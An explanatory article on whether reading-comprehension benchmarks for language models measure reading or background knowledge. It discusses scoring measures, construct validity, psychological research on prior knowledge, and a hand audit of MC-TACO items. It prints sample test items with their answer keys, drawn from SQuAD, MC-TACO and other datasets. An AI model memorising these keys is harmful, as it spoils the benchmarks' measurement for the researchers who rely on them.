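# Do reading-comprehension benchmarks measure reading or background knowledge?

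## How reading tests for language models are built and scored

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a fixed collection of texts and questions used to measure how well a computer program understands what it reads. Today the program is usually a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which also enables it to answer questions. The format comes from the classroom, and an early collection from 1999 held 600 real test questions for pupils in grades three to six. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to write 107,785 questions about 536 Wikipedia articles for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), which became the pattern for most later benchmarks.

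The case for testing comprehension with questions assumes that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it, a postulate that Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) state explicitly in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*. But a benchmark contains only a handful of questions per passage, written by particular people under particular instructions, so anyone who takes the score as a sign of understanding has to infer that the person or machine could answer other questions too.

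### Items and answer formats

Each test item has a passage, a question and an answer key. Passages range from a single sentence to roughly the length of an encyclopedia article. The key lists the accepted answer or answers, and a scoring program compares the model's output with them. Benchmarks differ most in the form of answer they require.

In SQuAD the answer is a span, a stretch of words copied from the passage. For one sample passage about rain, snow and hail, the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the correct answer is "gravity", which appears in the first sentence. Spans are easy to grade. Gardner and colleagues regard the format as disguised multiple choice, with about a hundred options and often far fewer, even though a paragraph contains many more possible spans. For example, if a question begins "What year" and the passage contains only one year, a model hardly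 needs the rest of the question.

School exams use open multiple choice. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collects 97,687 questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, each with four options and one correct answer. The options need not repeat the passage's wording, so the exam writers could ask for the best summary of a text or its author's attitude, which are hard to express with a span copied from the passage.

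In a less common format, the model labels each candidate answer as plausible or not. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) presents MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time. One of its questions is how long a company chairman spoke, and the model should accept "30 minutes" and "1 hour" but reject "9 hours". In the last format, free response, the model writes an answer in its own words. This format is the closest to how people use language models and the hardest to grade.

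A test's format helps determine its chance level, the score that guessing among the plausible answers would earn. With four options, it is 25%. A program that picked spans at random from SQuAD passages matched the answer key 1.3% of the time. But a question can have far fewer plausible answers than possible ones. ROPES, a benchmark about applying causes and effects to new situations, also takes spans as answers, yet most of its questions have just two plausible ones, such as "more" and "less". Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*, therefore treat a score of about 60% as little better than guessing.

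### One passage, three questions

Suppose a benchmark contains this invented passage:

> Marta put two loaves in the oven at six and walked down to the harbour to meet the ferry from Tallinn. The ferry was three hours late. When she got home, the kitchen was full of smoke.

Three questions come with it.

| Question | Key | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Marta go after she put the loaves in the oven? | the harbour | The first sentence |
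| What happened to the loaves? | they burned | The delay and the smoke, plus some idea of what an oven does to bread in three hours |
| Which country has Tallinn as its capital? | Estonia | Geography; the passage adds nothing |

A model that answers "the harbour", "they burned" and "Estonia" scores three out of three. Each correct answer adds the same amount to the total, and the output doesn't show whether the model got the answer from the passage. A model could earn the mark for "Estonia" without receiving the passage.

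Background knowledge is everything a reader uses to answer a question that the passage does not state, such as what ovens do, where Tallinn is, and which causes have which effects. Real questions are seldom as easy to classify as these three. SQuAD's question about precipitation resembles the one about the harbour because the passage contains the answer, but anyone who remembers school physics can answer it from background knowledge, as they would the one about Estonia.

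Language models remember a good deal of school physics. This is an example of parametric knowledge, which Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes as knowledge that a model takes in during training and holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even models that are small by current standards can hold a nontrivial amount of it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with three billion weights answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions correctly without a passage. A counterpart trained on anonymised text, which gave it little chance to store facts about particular people and places, answered 1.9% correctly.

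### Exact match and word overlap

Grading a multiple-choice answer takes one comparison. For spans and short free responses, the usual measure is exact match (EM), the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to an answer in the key. Rajpurkar and colleagues' scoring program ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "harbour" matched "the harbour". Exact match remains the default. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found some form of exact matching in 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks it reviewed.

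Exact match is harsh on answers that are right but a little too long or too short, and SQuAD therefore came with a second measure, F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the key. Recall is the share of the words in the key that also occur in the model's answer. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are. Take a case where the key is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article the answer has four words, two of them in the key:

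precision = 2/4 = 0.5; recall = 2/2 = 1

F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

Exact match gives this answer nothing. If a question has several acceptable answers, the program keeps the best F1 among them, and the benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions. The gap between the measures can be wide even for people, who scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 in SQuAD's own test. (Where the model labels candidates, as in MC-TACO, both measures run over candidates instead of words, and a question counts as an exact match only if every label is right.)

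Word overlap is a rough stand-in for agreement in meaning, and it can score wrong answers too high and right answers too low. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, give a ROPES question whose key is "tip B". The wrong answer "tip A" earns an F1 of 0.66, about the same as the answer with harmless extra words in the monsoon example. This score is consistent with a program that discards the "A" as an article, leaving one word with perfect precision and half the recall. Because of this problem, *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) reports only exact match on ROPES. Chen and colleagues also show a right answer scored too low. Asked who comes to pick up a package, a model answered "two men" where the key had "drug dealers". The men in the story were the drug dealers, and human judges gave the answer full marks, but two standard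 overlap measures gave it zero.

Current models tend to answer in sentences, which lowers their F1. "Marta walked down to the harbour to meet the ferry" is a good answer to the first question about Marta, but its F1 against the key "the harbour" is 0.22. Recall is perfect because the answer contains the key, but precision is 0.125 because only one of the answer's eight words (leaving out the articles) is in the key. A model that answered every question this way would get a low F1 on the benchmark even if it had found the right place in every passage.

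### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

Much of the evidence about reading benchmarks dates from around 2019, when researchers tested models differently than they do now. They usually fine-tuned a model first, which means they took a model that had already learned from general text and trained it further on the benchmark's own training questions. This typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. SQuAD's makers set aside 80% of their articles for training.

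*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the case for another method, prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model receives an instruction, sometimes some worked examples, and then the test item. The GPT-3 experiments typically used 10 to 100 examples, but sometimes one or none. For multiple-choice questions, the GPT-3 team compared the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the text, so the model did not have to write an answer. Most current results come from prompting general-purpose models.

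Fine-tuning and prompting give a model different ways to reach a correct answer. Fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of questions collected in the same effort as the test questions, often with the same patterns of wording, and the model can learn those patterns. If the correct option tends to be the longest, for example, a fine-tuned model can choose it without understanding the passage or the question. The GPT-3 paper lists this among the drawbacks of fine-tuning. A prompted model has not been trained this way, but it usually has far more parametric knowledge. GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia benchmark correctly with no documents to consult, which at the time beat every fine-tuned model tested under the same restriction.

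A model trained on a large part of the public web may also have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. The GPT-3 team searched their training data for such overlaps and tried to remove them, but a bug in the filter left some in place, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So if a fine-tuned model from 2019 answers a question without its passage, the first explanation to consider is the way people wrote the questions. For a prompted model from 2026, it is memory of the training data. Either explanation would still need evidence, and a finding about the older models may not apply to the newer ones.

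### What a score is evidence for

Long before anyone tested a language model, psychologists studied a version of this problem under the name construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The same SQuAD result can therefore be good evidence that a model finds facts in encyclopedia paragraphs but poor evidence that it follows an argument.

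Messick named two ways the inference can fail. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow and misses part of the ability. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) applies Messick's framework to machine reading and cites an earlier finding that more than 90% of SQuAD questions require only one sentence of the passage. A model could do very well on those questions and still be unable to connect information at the beginning of a page with information at the end.

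The other failure is construct-irrelevant variance, where the score also reflects something other than the ability being tested. This can lower scores, as when a model loses marks for answering in full sentences. It can also raise them, and one of Messick's examples of "irrelevant easiness" is a reading test whose passage some readers already know well. This happens occasionally in classrooms, but it is normal for a language model whose training data and test passages both include Wikipedia text. Messick thought that both failures affect every test to some extent, so it is important to measure their size, including how much of a model's reading score depends on the passage and how much the model would have scored from background knowledge alone.

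Whether these benchmarks measure reading or background knowledge matters because many organisations want language models to answer from documents they supply, such as contracts, patient records or the current tax code. Such a system is useful only if its answers follow the document, especially where it differs from what the model learned in training. Augenstein notes that models often ignore a supplied text when it conflicts with their stored knowledge. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine recent models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, where one official notice replaces another and the correct duty rate depends on the date. They asked the questions with no document, with the correct documents and with documents that a search system had found. The best average accuracy was 68.5%. No model exceeded 26.7% on the task of noticing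 that the supplied version of a rule did not apply to the case, and the models tended to follow a confident answer from memory over the authoritative text. A high score on questions like the one about gravity does not show whether a model would follow the passage over its memory, because in those questions the two agree.

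## Deciding whether background knowledge counts as reading

Whether background knowledge counts as part of reading depends on the task. A teacher who asks why the kitchen in a story was full of smoke expects the pupil to use what they know about ovens. A customs clerk who gives a language model a notice and asks for the current duty rate wants the rate in that notice, and the model's memory of older notices can only interfere. A benchmark's designers therefore have to decide which kind of reading to measure before anyone can say whether background knowledge has distorted the scores.

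### The case for counting knowledge

Psychologists who study reading mostly agree with the teacher. Their most influential theory is the construction-integration model, which Walter Kintsch proposed in *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (1988). It separates two results of reading. The textbase is the meaning the text itself expresses, a network of small idea units. The situation model is the reader's mental model of what the text describes, and building it usually takes prior knowledge.

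Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with two sentences about how blood flows down from the atria into the ventricles through valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader with only a textbase could recite the sentences and report that they are about valves. To work out how the heart functions, the reader also needs to know that it has an upper and a lower chamber on each side, which the sentences don't mention. Kintsch and Rawson hold that someone who fails to bring in that information has not really understood the text.

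The construction-integration model is named for the two steps by which knowledge enters comprehension. During construction, the words of the text activate much related knowledge, whether or not it is relevant. During integration, ideas that fit together strengthen one another and the rest fade. Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, describes an eight-sentence story about a woman who becomes annoyed on a trip to the grocery store. Readers use what they know about grocery shopping to connect the sentences. If the story mentioned her surprise at how much she had to pay, they would know that she paid at the checkout, and for groceries. Her annoyance isn't part of a typical shopping trip, but it stays in the situation model because it is in the text.

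Kintsch concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the text or the reader's knowledge matters more, since comprehension needs both. He adds that knowledge never dominates "except in degenerate cases", because the text constrains the interpretation so strongly. This claim is about fluent human readers. A language model's memory may well override the passage, so a benchmark designer can't assume that the passage will constrain the model's answers.

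The best-known evidence for the importance of knowledge comes from *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988). The researchers gave a 42-question baseball quiz to all 624 seventh and eighth graders at a Wisconsin school, then chose 64 of them for four groups of 16, which combined good or poor reading comprehension with high or low knowledge of baseball. Good and high meant above the 70th percentile, and poor and low meant below the 30th. Each pupil silently read a 625-word account of half an inning in five parts, and after each part re-enacted the play with wooden figures on a model field and retold it aloud. The researchers divided the text into 197 ideas and counted how many each pupil retold.

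| Average number of ideas retold, out of 197 | High baseball knowledge | Low baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

In Recht and Leslie's study, poor readers who knew baseball retold far more than good readers who didn't. Knowledge had a significant effect on every measure, including the re-enactment and a later summary. Reading ability had no significant effect when all eight measures were tested together. Recht and Leslie concluded that poor readers' knowledge could make up for their weak reading.

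Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, call the study "fatally flawed" as a comparison of knowledge with reading skill. Failing to detect an effect of skill is not evidence that skill has none, especially with 16 pupils in a group. Recht and Leslie also left out poor readers with very weak vocabularies, which narrowed the gap between the groups. These objections are sound, but Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn go too far when they say that the good and poor readers did not differ. Good readers retold about 19 more ideas on average. Given the spread that Recht and Leslie report, that difference would be statistically significant if retelling were the only measure (F is about 7.2, and the threshold about 4.0). One measure picked out afterwards is weak evidence, but most likely both skill and knowledge mattered, and baseball knowledge, which made a difference of about 64 ideas,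 mattered more for this text. The text was easy, at about fifth-grade level, and pupils could ask for help with unfamiliar words, so skill at decoding print had little chance to affect the results.

Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn prefer an older experiment by Bransford and Johnson, which doesn't depend on sorting people into good and poor readers. One of its passages describes a procedure that begins "First you arrange things into different groups depending on their makeup." Every word is familiar, but the text makes little sense until readers learn that it is about washing clothes. Another obscure passage describes a scene with balloons, a wire and a broken string. Participants who saw a picture of the scene before hearing the passage understood and remembered more than those who saw it afterward or not at all. Seeing the picture afterward would have been just as useful for guessing at answers,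 so the knowledge must have helped people make sense of the words as they heard them.

Background knowledge also helps more on some questions than on others. In *Background Knowledge and Comprehension*, Pearson, Hansen and Gordon (1979) had second graders read about spiders. Children who already knew a lot about spiders did significantly better on questions that required an inference, but not on questions whose answers the text stated. A benchmark of SQuAD-style lookup questions would therefore depend much less on a reader's knowledge than a benchmark of inference questions about the same passages.

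O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini tested 3,534 high school students in 2019 and found a threshold of knowledge below which comprehension suffered. According to Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)*, students fell below it when they did not know 59% of the terms in a topic. Readers' misconceptions also change the effect of knowledge, according to *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension*, a review of 23 studies of primary school children.

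### The case against

Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer questions from patient records. When asked which drug a patient takes for high blood pressure, the model names the one doctors prescribe most often, and the record happens to list that drug. The answer counts as correct, but the same answer would be wrong for a patient who takes a different drug. If most records in the test list the common drug, a model could score well from general medical knowledge without using the records.

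The knowledge in this example is true, and a doctor would want the model to have it, but it spoils the measurement because the model uses it in place of the record. Pupils who knew baseball, by contrast, still had to read the account to find out what happened in that half inning.

*MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025) scores the two abilities separately. Its 2,103 multiple-choice questions give one score for comprehension of the passage, one for the use of outside knowledge and one for reasoning. Most of the passage questions test whether the model stays faithful to a text that contradicts the facts, is inconsistent or lacks the answer. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.2% on the passage and 53.5% on outside knowledge, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 59.6% and 40.5%. Both models are old now, and the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of three small models had answered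 wrongly, so the absolute scores mean little. But Gemini did better on the passage and Llama did better on outside knowledge, so the hospital should have preferred Gemini, and someone who wanted a model to bring knowledge to a text should have preferred Llama. The overall averages, 55.3% for Llama and 59.3% for Gemini, don't show this difference.

### Two definitions of comprehension

Gardner and colleagues postulate that whoever can correctly answer arbitrary questions about a passage understands it, but they limit what background knowledge those questions should require. For example, if a passage is about a country that Trump visited, a question about that country's population requires the reader to identify the country and then recall a number that the passage doesn't contain. They consider this undesirable in a reading test because the population is not relevant to the passage.

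Gardner and colleagues also consider understanding a text in terms of what one already knows a key aspect of reading, and they would like more benchmarks to test it. For example, someone who reads that Bill loves Mary and that Mary has just been diagnosed with cancer should understand that Bill will be sad. The two positions are compatible if a relevant fact is one that helps the reader understand what the passage describes. Bill's sadness is part of the situation, while the size of the population has nothing to do with the visit. But the population would become relevant if the visitor boasted of having spoken to half the nation, because a reader would need to know it to see that the boast was absurd. Gardner and colleagues admit that the boundaries of reading comprehension are "very fuzzy". They ask designers to choose deliberately which aspects of understanding to test, and to build in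 protection against shortcuts from the start.

Sugawara and colleagues use Kintsch's terms to define comprehension as the process of creating a situation model that best explains the text and the reader's background knowledge. They use this theory of human reading to decide what a benchmark should test, though they don't insist that machines read as people do. They conclude that a benchmark should test whether the reader has built a model of the particular situation in the passage.

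Sugawara and colleagues give the example of a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep. To answer what would have happened if the mother had been awake, the reader needs a situation model, because they have to change one fact and work out the consequences. A system might answer "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" by looking for any place the passage mentions, although the question seems to require connecting several events. The researchers want benchmark designers to show that such shortcuts don't work, and suggest removing the feature a question supposedly tests and checking whether people can still answer it.

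The definitions lead to different conclusions about a model that answers every question on a test correctly from memory. The model has passed by Gardner and colleagues' postulate, at least on those questions, and only further questions could show that it hasn't understood the text. Under Sugawara and colleagues' definition, it hasn't comprehended anything, because it built no representation of the situation. The difference would shrink if the questions were truly arbitrary, since the model would eventually get one it couldn't answer from memory. A real benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so its designer also needs to consider how the model reaches its answers.

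Sugawara and colleagues also explain why nobody can simply filter out "knowledge" and keep "reading". Biases and knowledge are both patterns that help a model predict answers, but they differ in how widely they hold. If the longest option is usually correct in one dataset, that is a bias. It is common sense that showers take a few minutes, which holds across everyday life, though an unusual story could make it false. Factual knowledge holds throughout the real world without exception. Which patterns to filter out depends on what the designer wants to test. To test reading without factual knowledge, Sugawara and colleagues recommend using fictional or counterfactual situations.

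### Interpreting, filling gaps and replacing the text

Much of the disagreement goes away once the designer asks how knowledge contributes to a particular answer. It can help the reader interpret the text. In an example from *MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018), a waitress brings Rachel's order, and the next sentence is "She ate the food with great pleasure." Anyone who has been to a restaurant takes "she" to be Rachel. The passage still supplies the answer, and the reader uses knowledge of restaurants to understand it.

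Knowledge can also fill gaps in the text. In Kintsch and Rawson's example, "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", the reader infers that the door belongs to the car. The gap in the burnt loaves example is larger, and filling it takes both Marta's story and knowledge of ovens.

Background knowledge can also make the text unnecessary. A reader who has never seen Marta's story can still say that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia. Whether these uses of knowledge are legitimate depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

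| | Aim: understand ordinary writing | Aim: answer from a supplied document | Aim: test common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge helps interpret the text | Legitimate: "she" is Rachel | Legitimate: "payable net 30" on an invoice means within 30 days | Legitimate: a restaurant customer eats what she ordered |
| Knowledge fills a gap | Legitimate: the loaves burned | Only if the designer has said so: when a contract gives no notice period, the right answer is that it gives none | Legitimate, and the main thing to test |
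| Knowledge makes the text unnecessary | Spoils the score: Tallinn is in Estonia | Spoils the score: the usual drug, named without the record | Legitimate as a test of knowledge, but no evidence of reading: showers take minutes |

In practice, the hardest distinction is between using background knowledge to fill a gap in the text and using it in place of the text. In another of Ostermann and colleagues' examples, a man buys an oak and plants it in his garden, and the question is whether he dug the hole with a shovel or with his bare hands. The story doesn't mention a tool, so the reader has to fill a gap. But a reader without the story would also choose the shovel, because that is how people normally dig holes. Without Marta's story, a reader would guess that two loaves in an oven turned into bread, but the late ferry makes that guess wrong. A question that tests gap filling as part of reading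 therefore needs a passage whose details change the answer a reader would give from common sense alone.

### Two benchmarks that ask for common sense

Cosmos QA and MCScript were designed so that readers could not answer the questions by finding words in the passage. For *Cosmos QA*, Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write questions about roughly 21,900 short paragraphs from personal blogs. The resulting 35,588 multiple-choice questions covered causes, effects, likely facts about people and things, and what would have happened otherwise. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of 500 by hand and found that 93.8% required common sense.

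Huang and colleagues also wanted answering to require the passage. Three workers checked each question and reported, among other things, whether they could have answered it without the paragraph. If at least two workers picked the intended answer, but at least one said the paragraph was unnecessary or that the question needed no common sense, the researchers replaced the correct option with "None of the above". This affected 2,369 questions. The change removes the answer that a reader could have guessed, but someone who can reject the other options without the passage will still get the question right.

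Even the paper's opening example doesn't clearly meet the second aim. In it, a blogger describes how humbling it was to need help getting dressed and tying shoes. The question asks for a possible reason why the writer "needed someone to dress him every morning", and the correct option is a physical disability. The question repeats the most important clue, and the other explanations it offers are laziness and a lack of skill with hair. Many people would choose correctly without the blog post. A fine-tuned model that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline also did far better than chance without the paragraphs, though worse than with them.

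MCScript concerns script knowledge, or what people know about the usual steps, participants and objects of everyday activities such as baking a cake or taking a bus. Ostermann and colleagues tried three ways of collecting questions. When question writers saw the story, they stayed too close to its wording. When the researchers attached questions written for one story to another about the same activity, most made no sense. For the final version, the writers saw only the name of the activity and asked general questions about it. The researchers then paired each story with 15 randomly chosen questions about the same activity, and workers marked whether the story gave the answer, whether the reader had to infer it, or whether no answer was possible. Of the 13,939 questions in the finished dataset, 27.4% needed common sense.

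Because the question writers for the original MCScript did not see the stories, many of their questions had the same answer whatever the story said, as *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) reports. The answer to "Where did they wash their hair?", for example, was almost always in the shower. For the successor dataset, workers saw a story with certain sentences highlighted and wrote questions about details in those sentences. The researchers then deleted the sentences, so a reader had to reconstruct the missing details from the rest of the story and from knowledge of the activity. About half of the 19,821 questions in the new dataset needed this script knowledge. The best of three models answered 67% of them correctly, compared with 78% of the questions that the text answered. On the original MCScript, the same model had scored 79% and 81%, respectively.

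Deleting a sentence ensures that the story leaves something out, but readers may still not need the rest of the story to answer the question. One question in the new version is whether people put the nozzle in their tank before or after filling up with gas. A reader who has bought gas can answer that without the story. The question is a sound test of script knowledge, and the models of 2019 often failed questions like it, but as a test of reading it has the same flaw as the shower question.

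### What to write down before collecting questions

The designers of both datasets said clearly what knowledge the reader should bring. Ensuring that this knowledge would not be enough by itself was harder. A designer who writes that condition down at the start can check every new question against it. For a benchmark of answers from hospital records, the statement might be: "The passage supplies every fact in the answer. The reader must bring medical vocabulary and ordinary English, but knowledge of what doctors usually prescribe must not be enough by itself." For one that tests common sense as part of reading, it might be: "The passage supplies the particular events. The reader must bring everyday knowledge of what such events lead to, but neither that knowledge nor the wording of the question and its options may be enough by itself."

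## Tracing where the answer comes from in MC-TACO

Once a designer has written down what the passage must supply and what the reader must bring, anyone can check the questions against that statement by reading them. This is slow, but it needs no model and shows whether the passage contains the words that justify an answer. MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, is a useful case because its creators deliberately left those words out.

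### Auditing questions by hand

An auditor starts with a random sample of items, preferably no more than one per passage. For each item, they mark the smallest set of sentences that justifies the answer in the key, write down what else a reader would have to know, and note any answer that looks wrong. A second person then repeats part of the work. The table showing what a reader needs for each question about Marta contains such notes.

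Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) developed a labelling scheme for this kind of reading in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*. Their labels cover the type of answer, its correctness, the reasoning and grammar involved, and the background knowledge the reader needs. They applied the scheme to 300 items, 50 from each of six datasets, but did not include MC-TACO.

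Schlegel and colleagues divide that knowledge into two sorts. Factual knowledge can be written down as a set of facts. For example, one passage reports that "RB Cecil Sapp" scored a four-yard touchdown, and the question asks which position scored the shortest touchdown of the game. The reader has to know that RB is a position in American football. Intuitive knowledge is harder to list. Another question asks why Alexander the Great would have to declare an heir on his deathbed. The expected answer is "So that people know who to follow," but the passage gives only his companions' question and his reply.

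Of the 268 items that had an answer, 67 (25%) needed background knowledge. The share ranged from 10% in MS MARCO, which uses real search queries, to 40% in DROP, which asks for arithmetic on football reports and history articles. Intuitive knowledge was the more common kind in every dataset except one. In MultiRC, the multiple-choice dataset that MC-TACO took its sentences from, 22% of items needed background knowledge. That estimate is based on only 50 items, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%.

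In their audit, Schlegel and colleagues also judged the expected answer wrong or debatable in 38% of the MultiRC items and 46% of those from MS MARCO. One question is how long to roast six pounds of pork. The passage gives a time of 25 minutes per pound, but the question is marked as having no answer in the passage, so a model that correctly worked out 150 minutes would be marked wrong.

These labels depend on judgement. One researcher labelled all 300 items and a second labelled a fifth of them, and their agreement, measured as F1 over all the labels, was 0.82. A more serious limitation is that the scheme records what the passage lacks, but not whether the reader needed the passage. SQuAD's question about precipitation would get no knowledge label, although school physics is enough to answer it. An auditor who wants to separate reading from background knowledge should therefore also record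 whether a reader without the passage would give the same answer.

### How MC-TACO was made to leave out the answer

MC-TACO has 1,893 questions about five kinds of temporal common sense. The questions have an average of about seven candidate answers each, for a total of 13,225 question-answer pairs.

| Kind | What the question asks | Questions | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long an event takes | 440 | 9.4 |
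| Frequency | How often it happens | 433 | 8.5 |
| Typical time | When it happens | 371 | 6.8 |
| Ordering | What happens before or after it | 370 | 5.4 |
| Stationarity | Whether a state lasts for a very long time or indefinitely | 279 | 3.1 |

Zhou and colleagues chose random sentences from MultiRC and left out the surrounding paragraphs. Readers need several sentences to answer MultiRC's own questions, so a single sentence, about 18 words long on average, gives them much less information. The researchers then built the dataset in four steps.

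1. Online workers read a sentence and wrote questions about it, with one correct answer each. Every question had to concern one of the five kinds, and a word or phrase from the sentence must not be enough to answer it.
2. Two more workers checked each question against both conditions. The researchers kept it only if both approved, and each checker then added one correct and one incorrect answer. This made five candidates, three of them correct.
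3. Software expanded the list to as many as 20 candidates. It changed numbers and units by rule ("1 day" became "10 days"), used the language model BERT to replace single words, and searched a pool of 60,000 event phrases for alternatives to answers that described events.
4. Four workers labelled each candidate "likely", "unlikely" or "invalid". The researchers kept a candidate only if all four called it likely or all four called it unlikely.

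MC-TACO omits the answers from its sentences on purpose. If the workers properly applied the rule against answers in the sentence, every question needs background knowledge, compared with about a fifth of those in MultiRC. Zhou and colleagues provided no training set, because they expected a successful system to have learned about the world beforehand. They used 30% of the data for development, to show a system what the task was, and 70% for testing. When they fine-tuned BERT on increasing amounts of data, its performance levelled off after about 2,500 question-answer pairs.

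Zhou and colleagues nevertheless present the task as machine reading comprehension. That label fits the format, since the model receives a text, a question and some answers to judge, but it is misleading about the ability being tested. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which three of MC-TACO's four creators co-wrote, gives a better description. It calls the dataset "largely a test of background (common sense) knowledge" because the text lacks the information needed to answer.

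### Five questions under audit

*Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) includes one MC-TACO item of each of the five kinds. An audit of these items might look like this.

| Question | What the sentence supplies | What the reader must add | Same answer without the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long has it existed? | It may be older than the death of Abdalonymus | He was king of Sidon about 2,300 years ago | No, "it" could be anything |
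| How often does it rain in the summer? | Wet roads steam after summer rain | How often it rains, which depends on the place | Yes |
| When did Dürer die? | His parents died in 1502 and 1513 | How long people usually outlive their parents, or the date itself | Yes, if the reader knows the date |
| What happened after they were put in jail? | They had taken advantage of someone with a questionable loan program | What people do after going to jail | Probably |
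| Is she still in Ranchipur? | She meets a former lover there | How long such a stay might last | Unclear, since the sentence itself leaves room for doubt |

The Dürer question is partly about historical knowledge. Wenzel and Jatowt (2023), in *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition*, treat knowledge of particular facts, such as who was president in 2009, separately from common sense about time. The candidate answers for Dürer include "40 years later" and "April 6, 1528", the date he died, 15 years after his mother. A reader who knows that date has to reject "40 years later", which a reader going by ordinary lifespans might also accept. Whether knowing more history helps on this item depends on what the four workers knew.

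The question about rain has a different problem, because its answer depends on the road's location, which the sentence doesn't give. "Every month" would be a sensible answer in Manchester but a poor one in Athens, so the expected answer reflects the climate the workers had in mind.

Wrong candidates can also make the sentence unnecessary. *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a collection of tests of reasoning about time, shows an MC-TACO item about a man named Ransome and a young woman, Fern, who has declared her love for him. The question is how often they talk, and the candidates are "each century", "once a day", "once a century" and "every night". The declaration of love hardly matters, because no two people talk once a century. The expansion rules in the third construction step help explain such options, since one rule replaces "days" with "minutes", "months" or "centuries".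 A candidate that is wrong by a factor of thousands tests rough knowledge of human life, and a model can often reject it without knowing which event the question is about.

These items are illustrations, not a random sample, so they can't show how many of the 1,893 questions have each problem. *Conditional Generation of Temporally-ordered Event Sequences* (2020) reports that, across the whole dataset, 90% of the ordering questions about "before" or "after" ask what happened after an event. MC-TACO therefore provides much less evidence about whether a model can work out what happened before one.

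### Scoring the chairman's speech

The question about how long a company chairman spoke comes with this sentence: "Ratners's chairman, Gerald Ratner, said the deal remains of 'substantial benefit to Ratners.'" An auditor could mark "said" as evidence that he spoke, but nothing in the sentence indicates for how long. The answer key lists "30 minutes" and "1 hour" as correct and "9 hours" and "twenty seconds" as incorrect.

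The workers presumably imagined a speech or a shareholders' meeting. But the quoted words take only a few seconds to say, and a chairman speaking to a reporter by phone might well have finished within twenty seconds. By Schlegel and colleagues' standards, the answer is debatable even though four people agreed on it, because all four could have made the same assumption. Wenzel and Jatowt describe common sense about time as what the average person expects, which can differ from what happens in a particular case.

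Suppose a system accepts "30 minutes", "1 hour" and "9 hours", and rejects "twenty seconds". Two of the three answers it accepted are correct, and it found both correct answers:

precision = 2/3; recall = 2/2 = 1

F1 = (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match = 0, because one of the four labels is wrong

The mistake is close to one that BERT made. Zhou and colleagues report that it connected speaking with minutes and hours but failed to distinguish "1 hour" from "9 hours". F1 penalizes this error only slightly, while exact match gives no credit, on the assumption that anyone who knows how long speeches last would get all four labels right. Wenzel and Jatowt prefer exact match for this reason. They argue that a system that accepts "1.5 months" but rejects "6 weeks" is probably matching words, and that a measure that scores each candidate separately would still reward it for the first answer.

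The main results from 2019 were as follows.

| System | F1 (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 36.2 | 8.1 |
| Always "likely" | 49.8 | 12.1 |
| Always "unlikely" | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| ESIM with GloVe word vectors | 50.3 | 20.9 |
| BERT | 66.1 | 39.6 |
| BERT with unit normalization | 69.9 | 42.7 |
| Human expert | 87.1 | 75.8 |

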